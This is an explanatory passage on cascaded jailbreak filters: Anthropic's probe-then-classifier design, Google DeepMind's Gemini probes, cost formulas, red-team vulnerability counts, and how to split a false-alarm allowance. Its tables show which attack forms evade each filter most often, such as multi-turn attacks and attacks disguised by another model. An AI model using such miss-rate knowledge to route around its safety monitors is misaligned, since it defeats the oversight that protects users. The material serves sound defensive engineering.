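### The 2026 Constitutional Classifiers cascade

The latest published version of Anthropic's jailbreak filters starts with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations at each token. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

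When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Both scores are log-odds, so zero means even odds. Suppose the system blocks when the final score is above zero, and the classifier returns −3, which favours passing the exchange. If the probe returns 1, the final score is −0.8 and the exchange continues. If the probe returns 4, the final score is 0.85 and the system blocks. The classifier's score can therefore outweigh a mildly positive probe score but not a very high one.

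The probe escalated about 5.5% of production traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges were allowed through. OpenAI has used a related setup, where the first filter only detects the topic, such as biology, and the second checks for harm. A topic filter sends nearly all requests from biologists to the second filter, so the FPR for biologists depends almost entirely on the second filter.

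Anthropic combined the scores because the probe and the classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two separate classifiers did. With each system set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. Anthropic chose the best weights on the same data it used to report the result, which makes the combination look slightly better than it is, though equal weights did nearly as well. Anthropic compared the rankings on attacks, so the comparison doesn't establish that the probe and the classifier raise false alarms on different legitimate requests.

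### Computing costs

The cost of a two-filter cascade per item is

cost = c₁ + escalation rate × c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the first filter and c₂ the cost of the second. An earlier Anthropic cascade used a separate small classifier as its first filter, at about a third of the second's cost, and escalated about 10% of traffic. If c₂ is 1, the cost is 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433. The first filter accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, which is the share that Anthropic reports.

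Halving the escalation rate of that cascade would have saved only about 12%, because most of its cost came from screening ordinary traffic. Replacing the first filter with a probe removes nearly all of that screening cost. With c₁ close to zero and 5.5% escalation, the formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of 0.433. Anthropic also reports a roughly eightfold reduction.

The formula is less accurate for the earlier cascade. It predicts that the cascade would use 43% as much compute as running its second filter on everything, a 2.3-fold reduction, but Anthropic's figures imply only about a 1.8-fold reduction. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could come from rounding or from overheads that the formula leaves out.

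The table sets the computing costs beside the high-risk vulnerabilities that human testers found with the eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
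| Earlier two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The savings in computing are large and clear. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to computing if it guarded Claude Opus 4, whereas the filters from 2025 added 23.7%. The improvement in robustness over the earlier cascade is much less certain. If both cascades were equally vulnerable and the six discoveries were spread at random across the attempts, the cascade with the probe would still have had one or none of them about half the time. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found attacks on the earlier cascade that worked across all the questions, but these aren't included in the table.

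### Production probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has described a similar design for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they report that the work informed probes now running in Gemini products. Their cascade passes prompts whose probe score is below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends those in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to act as a classifier.

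In Anthropic's cascade, a second filter examines every exchange that the probe flags. Google DeepMind's cascade flags any prompt that scores above the upper threshold without consulting the language model, so its FPR can't fall below the share of legitimate prompts that score above that threshold, however good the language model is.

The probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash have different weaknesses, which is why combining them helps.

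| Test data | Measure | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | FPR | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | FPR | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | FPR | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long coding prompts | FPR | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | Miss rate | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns | Miss rate | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks inside long prompts | Miss rate | 3.0% | 6.1% |
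| Known jailbreaks | Miss rate | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by another model | Miss rate | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Some of these sets are small. For example, the rates for harmless security conversations are consistent with a set of 61 conversations, of which the probe would have flagged 7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.

Kramár and colleagues score the cascade with a single weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The cascade had a lower error than either part alone. Sending more prompts on to the second filter eventually raised the error, because the probe classifies some of them more accurately. However, the error bars are wide, and the paper reports neither a separate FPR for the cascade nor a flag rate from live traffic.

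The choice of weights strongly affects both error rates. When Kramár and colleagues cut the weight on misses to a fifth, the probe's FPR on ordinary prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but its miss rate on short attacks rose from 8.6% to 16.7%.

The paper's cost figures are hard to reconcile. In the main text, the best cascade sends about 8% of prompts to the language model, but an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. The paper also describes a cascade that beats Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Since the probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper than the language model, the cost formula implies that this cascade escalates about 2% of prompts. That cascade may use different thresholds from the best one.

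Long prompts can make such calculations inaccurate. One rejected probe flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A cascade built on it would have sent its longest prompts to the second filter and used far more compute than the share of escalated prompts suggests. An operator should measure escalation as a share of tokens as well as of requests.

### Dividing a false-alarm allowance

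An operator who caps the total FPR has to divide it among the filters. If any single filter can block a request, the combined FPR is at most the sum of the individual rates, however their errors are related (the union bound). With a cap of 0.1%, for example, five filters could each be allowed 0.02%.

Dividing the false-positive allowance equally among the filters is simple but usually wasteful. A better method is to assign it in small steps, each time to the filter that would catch the most additional attacks with it. The table gives hypothetical numbers for a total allowance of 0.06%, assigned in six steps of 0.01 percentage points.

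| Filter | Extra attacks caught by the 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 4th step | Equal division | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 40, 5, 3, 2 | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Tool results | 20, 18, 15, 10 | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| Output | 8, 2, 1, 1 | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Attacks caught | | 93 | 111 |

The extra attacks should be ones that no other filter catches. The operator can count these from the complete logs and give more weight to attacks that are much more harmful than others.

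The union bound leaves part of the allowance unused when filters raise false alarms on the same items. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes a single combined score instead. The operator expresses each filter's score as the number of standard deviations above its average on legitimate items, takes the highest of these for each item, and sets one threshold on that maximum. The threshold accounts for the overlap between filters because it is based on their combined results on legitimate data. The method works only if all the filters return scores for the same items.

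When that isn't possible, the operator can start with thresholds set by the union bound, measure the combined FPR on legitimate traffic, and lower the thresholds if it is below the target. The combined FPR is also easier to verify than each filter's FPR, because showing that one filter's FPR is below 0.02% takes five times as many legitimate items as showing that the combined FPR is below 0.1%.

In a cascade, the second filter's threshold alone can keep the overall false-positive rate under the cap. Anthropic used this approach in its earlier cascade for the 0.1% target on WildChat, so it could set the first filter's threshold to catch the vast majority of test attacks. Available compute, rather than the false-positive cap, then limits how much traffic the first filter can escalate.

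False-positive rates for filters that check different things need a common unit, such as the session. Suppose an operator wants false alarms in no more than 1% of an agent's sessions, and a typical session has five user messages, 100 tool results and 100 actions.

| Filter | Items per session | FPR per item | Share of the session allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | 5 | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Tool results | 100 | 0.004% | 0.4% |
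| Actions | 100 | 0.005% | 0.5% |

The message filter can have four times the action filter's FPR and still use only a fifth as much of the allowance. The union bound also covers repeated checks within a session, so the 1% limit holds even if false alarms cluster, as long as sessions average no more items than assumed.
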